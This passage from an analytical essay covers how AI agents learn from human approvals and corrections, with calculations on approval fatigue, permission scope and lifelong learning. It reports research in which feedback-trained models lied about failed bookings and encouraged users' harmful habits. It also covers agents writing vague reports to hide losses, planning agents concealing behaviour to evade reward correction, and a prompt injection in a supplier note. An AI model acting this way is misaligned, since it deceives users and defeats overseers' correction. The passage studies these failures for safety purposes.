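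Late feedback limits the method more severely for agents than for chatbots. A model can rewrite a bad paragraph after a complaint, but a correction cannot restore a deleted file, and many users will never discover what an agent deleted. Complaints about caution, such as "stop asking and just do it", arrive immediately. If developers trained on both kinds of complaint without adjusting for this difference, the training data would probably contain many more complaints about unnecessary questions than about serious harm. Continued training on users' reactions can also cause a model to drift from its earlier behaviour or manipulate people into approving.

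### How far a refusal reaches

With any of these methods, the agent has to decide which future actions a correction covers. If an agent offers to free disk space by deleting a folder and the user answers "no", she could mean at least three things.

| What the user means | May the agent delete another folder? | May it compress another folder? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't delete this folder | Yes | Yes |
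| Don't delete anything | No | Yes |
| Leave my files alone, I'll buy a bigger disk | No | No |

Suppose the agent gives these meanings probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Deleting another folder then has a 50% chance of being acceptable, while compressing one has an 80% chance. The agent offers to delete a different folder, and she refuses again. If she would refuse 20% of other folders even under the first meaning, the probability of that meaning drops to 17%, while the second rises to 50% and the third to 33%. The two refusals make it likely that she objects to more than the particular folders, but they don't show whether she objects to deletion or to the whole approach.

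An agent that reads a refusal too narrowly will keep proposing slight variations of what the user rejected, or may carry them out if they don't need approval. One that reads it too broadly will give up on work the user still wants. Until the user explains the refusal, the agent should usually assume the broader meaning for actions it can't undo, because the missed benefit is small compared with the possible loss. A better approval request would let the user answer "not this folder", "no deletions" or "find another way".

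In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend that permission systems make this distinction. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then ran a wider survey of 115. Participants based their decisions on how risky and far-reaching an action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access and stricter about sensitive data, special privileges, destructive actions and anything outside the task they had set.

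A refusal can therefore depend on circumstances that the command doesn't show. A user may refuse to let an agent reset a database that customers use, yet approve the same command on a test copy. If a permission model records only the command and the answer, it will wrongly block resets of the test copy after a refusal or, more dangerously, allow resets of the real database after an approval. The software needs to save where the agent was working and what the user had asked for, along with her answer. The study relies on people's accounts of their own behaviour, so it is better evidence of what they consider relevant than of what they check under pressure.

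### When one approval seems to cover the next action

An approval should also have limits. Permission to delete last week's test results doesn't necessarily cover this week's, even if the command is the same, because the folder now contains different files. Permission to delete one folder also doesn't cover its parent folder. Salerno and colleagues distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. A user may give an agent access to an entire disk because that is the only setting available, but expect it to work only in one project.

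Salerno and colleagues warn against assuming that repeated approval reflects a stable preference, since people may approve because they are tired of being asked. Hedwig uses repeated approvals as evidence of a lasting preference, so five approvals of changes to a minor file make it less likely to ask about that file in later sessions. People's willingness to approve also depends on how well the agent has been doing. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, 17% of people never gave permanent data access to a tool that requested only necessary data, compared with 26% when the tool also requested data it didn't need. A permission that someone gave after an agent had worked well for a month may no longer represent her view after the agent makes a bad mistake.

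The classifier that checks Claude Code's actions sometimes allows an action because it misreads what the user approved, Anthropic reported in March 2026. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in the cases it missed, the classifier had often identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had already consented.

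Better estimates of harm would not prevent this kind of failure, because the estimate was right and the mistake was about what the earlier approval covered. Tang and colleagues found that models often recognised a risk and took it anyway. Misreading consent is one way this can happen in a system that checks every action. If a user says, "Clean up the old branches," she has clearly authorised some deletion, but the classifier still has to establish whether she meant the particular branches the agent is about to delete, including any that belong to her colleagues.

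One safeguard is to save each approval together with its limits. The record could state that the user allowed the agent to delete one named folder, once, after it had shown her that a backup existed, rather than just "user allows deletion". A program could then compare each new action with those limits and ask again if the target or the size of the possible loss had changed, or if there was no longer a backup. The user would have to answer more questions than under a general permission, although she could extend an approval to a whole project or a fixed period. However, if she approved the first request without reading it, the detailed record would not reflect a real decision.

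## How much a person's approval tells the agent

Studies published in 2026 suggest that people often approve dangerous actions almost as readily as safe ones. An agent that learns from these approvals will conclude that an action is safe when nobody has checked it. The more often a person would approve a harmful action, the less their approval should lower the agent's risk estimate.

### How often people stop a dangerous action

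The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Before replacing permission prompts with an automated check by default, the company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

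Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people stop examining requests after seeing many harmless ones. Yet fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since about 83% of testers missed the danger even early in a session. Some of the decline may also reflect differences between people, because those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

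The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so having a person review those commands would have caught about 5% of the check's misses and raised the total blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Commands that got past the check also tended to get past people, so multiplying the two error rates doesn't give the share that would get past both.

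Anthropic was testing its own product, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have paid less attention than they would have with their own files at risk. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can estimate an average error rate across people but not the rate for any one person. It is strong evidence that human review can fail badly, but much weaker evidence that a given user stops one dangerous command in seven.

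Anthropic found that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless, so the first figure doesn't prove carelessness. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people object when a question gives them something to disagree with, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they have spotted a danger. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

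Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. About 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used agents. An agent therefore can't judge the quality of someone's approvals from their general carefulness or stated worries.

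These are self-reports from volunteers, and not all of them suggest inattention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of practitioners had become less careful about permission requests over time and 21% approved by default, but 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain special privileges. So a reviewer's error rate may be lower for deletions than it is overall.

Reading a prompt carefully also helps less when the prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, people had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not reveal what the command would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it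 allows whatever is in the script to run. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent. People rarely publish reports about prompts that worked, so these reports can't be used to estimate how often review fails.

### When people write the rules themselves

People who are bad at answering approval prompts might do better by setting rules once, when they have time to think. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

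| Design | What the person did | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Answered 18 prompts | 60% | 40% |
| Automated review | Answered the 10 prompts that a model passed on | 54% | 46% |
| Her own rules | Chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which delayed the decision until the agent was waiting for an answer, and then they usually said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under this design. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

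In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the agent should never take a particular action, but under her rule the agent still asked her about it. In 24 of these cases, participants had changed their minds and approved the action. An agent that learned only from the later answers would miss the earlier objection.

Yan could not establish why approval was so much higher in the third group. Those participants saw only the actions that their own rules had marked "ask", which confounds the comparison of approval rates. The difference in blocking between the rules and automated review also became unreliable after correction for multiple comparisons. "Overreach" is a loose measure of harm, because some people may have been glad of $12 travel insurance they hadn't requested. It is still hard to assign a person one fixed error rate, since approval of reading private messages ranged from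 35% to 74% depending on the design.

### What one answer about the folder is worth

Suppose the agent puts a 5% chance on the folder being someone's only copy, with the usual values of +1 and −50 and a penalty of 0.2 for interrupting. Its owner reviews requests like the average tester, so she stops 13.6% of dangerous deletions and approves the other 86.4%. Assume that she approves 99% of safe ones. If she says yes,

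P(only copy | approval) = (0.05 × 0.864) / (0.05 × 0.864 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 4.4%

Her approval barely changes the estimate, because she is almost as likely to approve when the folder is valuable as when it isn't. If the agent instead believes that she stops 95% of dangers, it lowers her chance of approving when the folder is valuable from 0.864 to 0.05. Its estimate then drops to 0.3%, and it deletes the folder. At the correct estimate of 4.4%, that deletion has an expected value of −1.24.

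A refusal is much more informative than an approval. It raises the agent's estimate that the deletion is dangerous from 5% to about 42%, because she refuses 13.6% of dangerous deletions and only 1% of safe ones. The 1% is an assumption, since Anthropic did not publish how often its testers refused safe commands. If she refused 3% of safe deletions, a refusal would raise the estimate to 19%. Both estimates are far above the 2% limit for deletion.

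The agent could also ask and simply obey. With a 5% risk, the chance that the folder is disposable and she approves is 94.05%, and the chance that it is valuable and she approves anyway is 4.32%. Asking and obeying is therefore worth

0.9405 × 1 − 0.0432 × 50 − 0.2 ≈ −1.42

Leaving the folder alone is worth 0, and a truthful answer would have made the same question worth 0.75.

| Share of dangers she stops | Estimate after approval | Estimate after refusal | Value of asking and obeying |
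|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 4.8% | 21% | −1.63 |
| 13.6% (average tester) | 4.4% | 42% | −1.42 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 4.2% | 47% | −1.33 |
| 95% (a trusting agent's assumption) | 0.3% | 83% | +0.62 |

In the top row, asking is worse than deleting without a question, which is worth −1.55, because the interruption loses more value than her few refusals save. Asking and obeying would be better than leaving the folder alone only if she stopped at least 70% of dangers. With the average tester, asking is not the best choice at any level of risk. The agent does better by deleting the folder when the risk is below about 2%, and by leaving it alone when the risk is higher.

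An agent that used these figures would leave the folder in place even if the owner said yes, which would puzzle her. Her approval is permission as well as evidence, and she is entitled to delete her own work. If the agent still has doubts after a quick "yes", it should explain them and ask her to confirm, which is also more likely to produce an answer worth learning from.

Similar errors arise when developers train a model to predict approvals. A model that predicted the testers perfectly would give a clearly dangerous command an 86% chance of approval. With the thresholds in Hedwig's demonstration, the command would go ahead unless a hard constraint stopped it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how this could become a cycle. If developers reward an agent for approvals, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are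 easy to skim, which make people review less carefully. Theirs is a position paper and does not measure such a cycle, but the cycle could arise without any developer wanting tired reviewers, if a tired person's "yes" counts as much as a considered one.

### Why ten approvals may be worth no more than one

Suppose a program has created ten folders, and either all of them hold only copies or none do. The agent again puts the chance that they all hold only copies at 5%. It asks about each folder in turn and receives ten approvals.

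If the agent treats these as ten independent judgements from an average tester, each one multiplies the odds of harm by 0.864/0.99, or about 0.87. After ten, the estimated probability of harm is 1.3%. This is below the limit, so the agent deletes everything.

But the 13.6% could be an average of two very different states of attention. Suppose the owner reads prompts in one session out of seven and clicks "yes" to everything in the other six. When she reads, she refuses 95% of dangerous requests and 7% of safe ones. Over many sessions, she still refuses about 13.6% of dangerous requests and approves 99% of safe ones. If all ten approvals come in a single session, the agent's estimate of the risk ends at 4.6%, slightly higher than the 4.4% after the first approval. A long run without a refusal suggests that she isn't reading, so the later approvals partly cancel the weak evidence from the first.

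A single lapse of attention can explain all ten answers. Spreading the questions over several days or several people helps, but less if everyone shares the same mistaken belief, such as that folders with "tmp" in the name are always disposable.

### Why rare harm takes so long to rule out

Even perfect feedback is slow to show that a rare harm is rare enough. If each deletion independently causes harm with probability r, the chance of n deletions without harm is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest r that still leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean record is the 95% upper bound, which is close to

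r ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 150 clean deletions, the bound is 2%. In the earlier calculation, 250 truthful approvals brought the average estimate below 0.4%, but the upper bound after those approvals is 1.2%, three times as high.

These numbers are manageable for a loss of 50, but they quickly become impractical for worse losses. If an agent clearing some space might destroy a customer database worth 10,000 times the benefit, the acceptable rate of harmful deletions is about 1 in 10,000. Showing that the true rate is lower takes about 30,000 deletions in a row without harm, or 600 days at 50 deletions a day.

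A trial counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed the harm. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the damage, 10% of users discovered it only later and 8% remained unaware of it. If the only check is a reviewer who stops 13.6% of dangers, the agent would need about 220,000 actions that the reviewer found nothing wrong with, and more if the reviewer's attention varies. The trials must also resemble the cases that matter. Deleting 30,000 of one program's temporary files without harm shows that those files are disposable, but it is almost no evidence about a folder called "thesis".

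### Fewer questions, in better places

If questions use up a reviewer's attention, an agent that asks fewer of them may be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A language model scores each action for risk, and the system passes those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews. Each further review then lowers the chance of catching a danger by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

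With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system asked about everything. The best setting passed on 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the figures were 39% and 22%. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows directly from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people.

Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that asking less would help less in practice. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, whereas the testers stopped only about 17% of dangers early in a session. In the folder example, keeping the owner as fresh as those testers raises the value of asking and obeying from −1.42 to −1.33, which is still much worse than leaving the folder alone. For asking to be worthwhile, the questions would also have to be easier to answer well.

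One way to achieve both is to ask about larger units of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask a person to decide once on a plan instead of prompting them at each step. People scrutinise plans more, but a plan covers only what the agent intends to do. The developer with the 614 junctions would probably have approved a plan to clear out an old test copy.

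Reviewing the effects of the agent's changes would have helped him more. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes in a holding area until the user accepts them. The user sees one list of the files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, so the deletion of 48,000 live files would have been hard to overlook. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could inspect and undo their own changes reversed the damage in 8. The changes in the other 3 stayed in the holding area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system matched the usual success rate with fewer interruptions.

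Like a backup, staging mainly reduces the severity of mistakes, so the agent can accept a much higher risk before asking. Zhong and colleagues still require a question before sensitive reads, because nobody can undo a password leak. A person who accepts the final list without reading it also loses the protection, but she has one list to read instead of hundreds of prompts.

### Showing what the action will do

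People may also judge better if the prompt describes the consequence and not just the command. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it. The recipient and file name look fine, so only someone who knows what went into the file several steps earlier can see the problem.

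The researchers showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in total. Each volunteer used one of four displays. The last two displays gave the same facts, but the fourth also linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect above the buttons. The table's two right-hand columns apply each display's error rates to the folder, starting from a 5% risk.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Folder: estimate after approval | Folder: value of asking and obeying |
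|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 3.1% | −0.70 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 2.5% | −0.43 |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 1.9% | −0.18 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 1.5% | +0.01 |

Better displays clearly make an approval more informative. With the best display, a "yes" brings the estimate below the limit for deletion, and asking becomes very slightly better than leaving the folder alone. But people took twice as long to read that display as the plainest one, so this small gain would disappear if the interruption penalty rose with reading time. They also refused more of the safe requests.

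Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests under each of the last two displays.

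Hossain and colleagues also warn that real users will not meet danger in half of their prompts, as the study's volunteers did. Seeing danger that often gives people reason to stay alert. This may partly explain why volunteers with the plainest display stopped 45% of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers, who saw one planted command in a session, stopped 13.6%. The comparison is rough because the commands and participants also differed. Nobody has yet shown that a good display keeps people alert when almost every request is harmless.

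A statement of consequences is only as reliable as the system that produces it. The team's monitor detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. If the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer sees a reassuring summary, and her approval may be less informative than it would have been with a plain prompt.

### Measuring the reviewer

The calculations above used averages from other people. An agent would do better with its own user's error rate, preferably one for each kind of action. It cannot get this from a record of her approvals, because the record would look the same whether she reviewed safe requests carefully or approved dangerous ones carelessly.

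A person's behaviour gives indirect clues about how carefully they are reviewing requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review time drops while approvals stay constant, whether disagreement fades over a session and whether the person still asks for more information when the stakes rise. For the owner who reads in one session out of seven, an approval known to come from a reading session would lower the estimate from 5% to 0.3%, while one from a clicking session would leave it at 5%. However, review time alone is a poor measure of quality. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study spent a median of 39 seconds per decision with the full log and still approved a third of the unsafe requests.

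A more direct method is to plant known errors, or "canaries", among the real requests and count how many the reviewer stops. Approving a planted command must have no effect, as in Anthropic's test. Mitchell and colleagues propose that missing a canary could trigger a break or a handover to someone else. The agent could also use the results in Bayes' rule, giving less weight to approvals from a session in which the reviewer missed one.

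Measuring one person accurately this way takes many prompts. If she stops 3 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of her rate is 15%, but a 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%. If she stops 18, the interval runs from 68% to 99%, so her rate could still be below the 70% needed to make obeying her worthwhile in the folder example. With one planted error in every 50 prompts, those 20 checks would take 1,000 prompts, and her habits could change in the meantime.

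Designers must also decide what counts as an error. When Turan had language models play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one labelled 87. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, but the disagreement is plausible. Designers should therefore plant requests that almost any owner would reject. Such requests are easier to spot than subtle dangers, so an owner's score will probably overstate how well she catches the rest.

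Planted checks are also a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge staff, and that people may aim for a good score instead of reviewing well. A user who knows about the checks may look harder at every prompt in case it is one of them. That makes her approvals of real prompts more informative, but her score measures how she reviews while the checks continue, so the agent shouldn't assume it still applies after they stop.

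## Learning from few corrections over an agent's lifetime

An estimate of a reviewer's error rate goes out of date, and so does most of what an agent learns from people. This matters less for an agent that stops learning before release, because its developers can test the finished version. A lifelong learning agent keeps changing throughout deployment, so a mistaken lesson one month affects which situations it meets the next, and therefore what it can learn. It then learns from a few human corrections and a much larger amount of experience that nobody has checked, which can outweigh them.

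### Fewer corrections per action

Chatbots receive a lot of feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method of training on users' replies described earlier, used a language model to classify the messages in over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of users' messages asked for another attempt and gave feedback or clarification, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were requests of this kind. Satisfied users mostly leave or change the subject, so a system that learns from conversations has to infer success mainly from the absence of complaints.

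An agent that works alone for hours gives people fewer chances to comment. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under its automated check than under the previous default. One engineer at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three proposed code changes to review in the morning. A user who corrected one action in 50, and only when the agent paused, would correct one in 450 if runs became nine times as long. The loss of information is probably smaller than this suggests, because many of the lost pauses were prompts that people approved without much thought. But the remaining corrections are harder to interpret, since a complaint in the morning could be about any of several hundred actions.

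Agents can partly make up for having few corrections by sharing what they learn. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes 16 two-armed robots that trained one shared policy on their own runs and on human interventions, and averaged 95% success across eight tasks. *SOP* (2026) compared training with one, two and four robots and found that the time needed to reach 80% success fell roughly in proportion to the number of robots. If one robot meets a hazard once in 1,000 hours, a fleet of 16 meets it about every 63 hours, and one correction can protect the whole fleet, though a careless correction also reaches every robot.

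The human role can shrink further in larger fleets. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), with 96 robots, operators reset the scene and label each run's outcome but do not demonstrate better actions. If the label records only whether the task succeeded, a robot that places a cup correctly after narrowly missing a vase gets the same label as one that stayed well away from the vase.

### How long one refusal lasts

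Suppose an agent's initial beliefs about folders are worth 20 past cases, one of them harmful, so it starts with an estimate of 5%. It then adds every outcome that somebody has confirmed:

estimate = (1 + harms) / (20 + harms + safe outcomes)

At the usual values of +1 for a safe deletion and −50 for a harmful one, deletion is worthwhile only if the estimated probability of harm is below 1/51, or about 2%. The estimate reaches 1/51 after 31 safe outcomes and falls below it after the 32nd. If the owner refuses once at the start and the agent counts her refusal as a harm, the estimate rises to 2 in 21, or 9.5%, and the agent then needs 82 confirmed safe outcomes to get below the threshold. Each further refusal adds another 50 to that number.

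That may be appropriate if she refused because the folder was valuable. But if she was about to join a call and didn't want to think about it, the agent has drawn a strong conclusion from a refusal that had nothing to do with the folder. The agent could reduce this error by weighting the refusal by its reliability. For the average tester in the previous section, a refused action had about a 42% chance of being dangerous. Counting the refusal as 0.42 of a harm and 0.58 of a safe outcome lowers the requirement from 82 to 52.

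However, the agent may never see any of those outcomes. While its estimate is 9.5%, it should leave such folders alone, so it doesn't learn whether deleting them would have been safe. The estimate can stay at 9.5% for years, even if the owner would have approved every later request. But a mistaken approval leads to more deletions, one of which may eventually cause a loss that somebody notices. Mistaken prohibitions therefore tend to last longer than mistaken approvals, and many of them can build up as the agent keeps learning.

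The agent can escape this problem by gathering evidence without taking the risk. It could check what the folder contains, ask the owner whether her old refusal still applies, or move the folder to a holding area and see whether anyone looks for it. The last method works only if the agent waits for months.

### When old corrections should fade

People change their minds, and their surroundings change too. Jin and colleagues noticed that some users' needs shifted during their conversations. Plaut and colleagues prove guarantees for agents with a mentor, but they assume that the mentor's policy stays the same, so the guarantees don't cover such shifts.

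A simple way to keep up is to let old evidence fade, for example by multiplying all the counts by 0.99 before adding each new case. The agent then needs 60 safe outcomes to overcome one refusal, instead of 82. But after 500 safe deletions, it puts the risk of harm at 0.013%, or less than once in 7,000, even though it effectively remembers only about 100 cases. The complete record supports an estimate of 0.38%.

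The error occurs because the agent lets its initial belief fade along with its observations. If it keeps the initial belief of 1 in 20 at full weight and lets only the observations fade, its estimate can never fall below about 0.8%. That is low enough to allow deletion, but still high enough that asking the owner would be worthwhile if the owner answered truthfully.

An agent should not forget a hazard just because time has passed. If it has avoided a machine for a year, it has seen no evidence that the machine is safe. Somebody may have repaired the machine, so the agent's estimate of the risk should gradually return towards its estimate for an unfamiliar machine, which could still be considerable.

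Corrections about convenience, such as how to name files, can fade safely because a mistake does little damage and the user can repeat herself. A correction about permanent harm should last until someone withdraws it or the agent learns that the reason no longer applies. The agent can judge that more easily if it has stored the reason. "Don't delete anything until the backup finishes" stops applying when the backup is done, but "never follow junctions when you clean up" has no natural end. Permissions should usually expire sooner than prohibitions, because an agent that acts on an outdated permission can destroy someone's work, while one that follows an outdated prohibition mostly wastes disk space.

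### New training overwrites old lessons

A neural network can also lose a correction that is still valid. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) explain in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that a neural network uses the same weights for all states, so training on familiar situations also shifts its estimates for situations it no longer meets, including dangerous ones. Eventually the agent tries the dangerous action again. An agent that stores a separate value for every state in a table never forgets a dangerous state.

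A bigger penalty does not solve this, because it has no effect once records of the danger have dropped out of the training data. In the Pong experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the probability a skilled agent assigned to a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 30%.

Language models can lose safe behaviour in a similar way. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as forgetting, in which training on new, harmless data disturbs weights that the model needs to refuse harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself, and that the decline accumulated over successive rounds. One agent explicitly refused harmful instructions before this training and carried them out afterwards.

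### Learning from success alone

An agent can become less safe even if its weights never change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested agents that save notes on completed tasks and retrieve the most relevant ones for each new task. All the notes came from harmless tasks. The researchers then measured how often the agents carried out harmful instructions. The stored experience made the agents less safe every time, across seven language models and three sets of tests.

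Longer instructions alone can change a model's behaviour, so the team also tested replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length. These are the results for three of the models on harmful tasks in a web browser.

| Model | Harmful tasks carried out without notes | With notes | With equally long instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
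| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The content of the notes therefore seems to be responsible. *SEABench* (2026) criticises earlier work on self-improving agents for comparing overall safety before and after learning without showing that the learning caused the failures. The comparison with equally long instructions partly addresses that criticism.

Zhao and colleagues read through cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, and found that most of the notes had only shown the agent how to carry out a procedure. In up to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the notes had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. These agents may have looked safe earlier because they couldn't complete the task. No model returned to its original level of safety as it gathered more experience, and retrieving more notes at once made GPT-4o less safe.

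The researchers then added notes from 50 harmful tasks. Notes on refusing these tasks largely prevented the decline in safety, but GPT-4o also completed fewer harmless tasks. It had become more reluctant in general, much as it did when Groschupp and colleagues gave it people's feedback on app permissions.

These tests measure whether an agent refuses harmful instructions, not whether it recognises a hidden risk in an ordinary request. Still, the same mechanism could easily affect the folder, because an agent with notes on 200 successful clean-ups has no examples of when to stop deleting files.

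### Rewarding what people can see

Feedback on results rewards an agent for results that look good to the person judging them. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on users' reactions to each clean-up. A user gives it +1 when she gets her space back, or −50 if she discovers in time that her only copy is gone. If 5% of the folders are valuable and q is the share of losses that users discover before the next training run, deletion earns an average score of

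1 − 2.55q

If users discover every loss, deletion gets the correct score of −1.55. If they discover fewer than about 39% of losses, deletion scores better than leaving the folders alone, which scores 0. The agent can also raise its score by making losses harder to discover. When users discover half the losses (q = 50%), deletion scores −0.275. If the agent starts writing vague reports that reduce q to 10%, the score rises to +0.745. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because if the agent's reports vary, training will favour the vaguer ones.

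In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of behaviour by repeatedly training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give negative feedback if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

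In another task, users talked about problems such as drug use, and some gave positive feedback when the model encouraged the harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them from how they described themselves. It encouraged their habits but still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to prevent this behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to detect. Scores on ordinary tests for flattery and toxic language often did not change after training on user feedback.

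The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers deliberately chose situations in which manipulation would be rewarded. The results show that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it does. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others from the same period, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct.

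Later work has moved closer to training on real users. Jin and colleagues trained a model on recorded conversations, and had to filter out low-quality feedback for the method to work well. They tested personalisation, instruction-following and reasoning, but not whether the training also encouraged the model to manipulate people.

### Letting a little feedback steer a lot of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton proposed that agents rely much less on human judgement of individual actions and learn mainly from measurable consequences, such as a user's heart rate, exam results, costs or error rates. A neural network would combine these signals into a reward, which the agent would learn to pursue through its plentiful experience. The user's scarce feedback would adjust the network to improve the reward.

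For a disk-cleaning agent, the reward might be

w₁ × space freed − w₂ × program errors − w₃ × files restored from backup

where feedback sets the weights w₁ to w₃. The agent could process thousands of folders between two complaints. Each complaint would change the weights and therefore affect every later deletion, so one remark could have a large influence. Silver and Sutton argue that people could gradually correct a bad reward this way. If an agent's job were to make paperclips, for example, signs of human concern could change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources.

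Critics who work on AI alignment object that this proposal leaves the hardest part unsolved, because adjusting the weights helps only if some combination of the signals rewards the right behaviour. In the disk example, no choice of weights penalises losing a file that has no backup, because nobody can restore it. An agent that pursues the reward very effectively may also find unwanted ways to improve the signals, such as turning off error reports.

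The critics also worry that feedback changes the reward only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action was irreversible. An agent that plans far enough ahead might foresee that people will change its reward if they object to its behaviour. It could then hide the behaviour to keep pursuing its current reward, and feedback would no longer correct it.

One reply is that developers have long dealt with bad rewards by watching agents misbehave and adjusting the training. The critics accept that this can work until agents can anticipate and evade the adjustment, so the disagreement is mainly about what happens after that. Another reply is that an agent that never stops learning will soon gain experience of any new situation. This is reasonable for common mistakes that people can undo, but it does not cover irreversible actions or situations that the agent avoids.

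Silver and Sutton present their idea as a sketch and acknowledge that it can't guarantee perfect alignment. They also accept that people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. They expect the time needed for real-world trials to provide some safety by slowing progress, but this would not slow an agent that deletes files in seconds. The proposal seems well suited to frequent, measurable harms, but rare harms that don't show up in any signal would still need explicit constraints.

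### Keeping corrections in the training data

Suppose an agent has received 50 corrections and trains on batches of 64 records drawn at random from its log. When the log contains 10,000 records, about one batch in four includes at least one correction. Once the log grows to a million, about one batch in 300 does. Replay counteracts this dilution by reserving part of every batch for important old examples.

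Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, use weights for a similar purpose in Sirius, their system for robots that learn while a person supervises them. It divides the data into human demonstrations, human takeovers, ordinary robot actions, and robot actions in the roughly two seconds before a takeover. The robot learns to imitate the recorded actions, with the weight for each class given by

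weight = desired share of the training data / actual share

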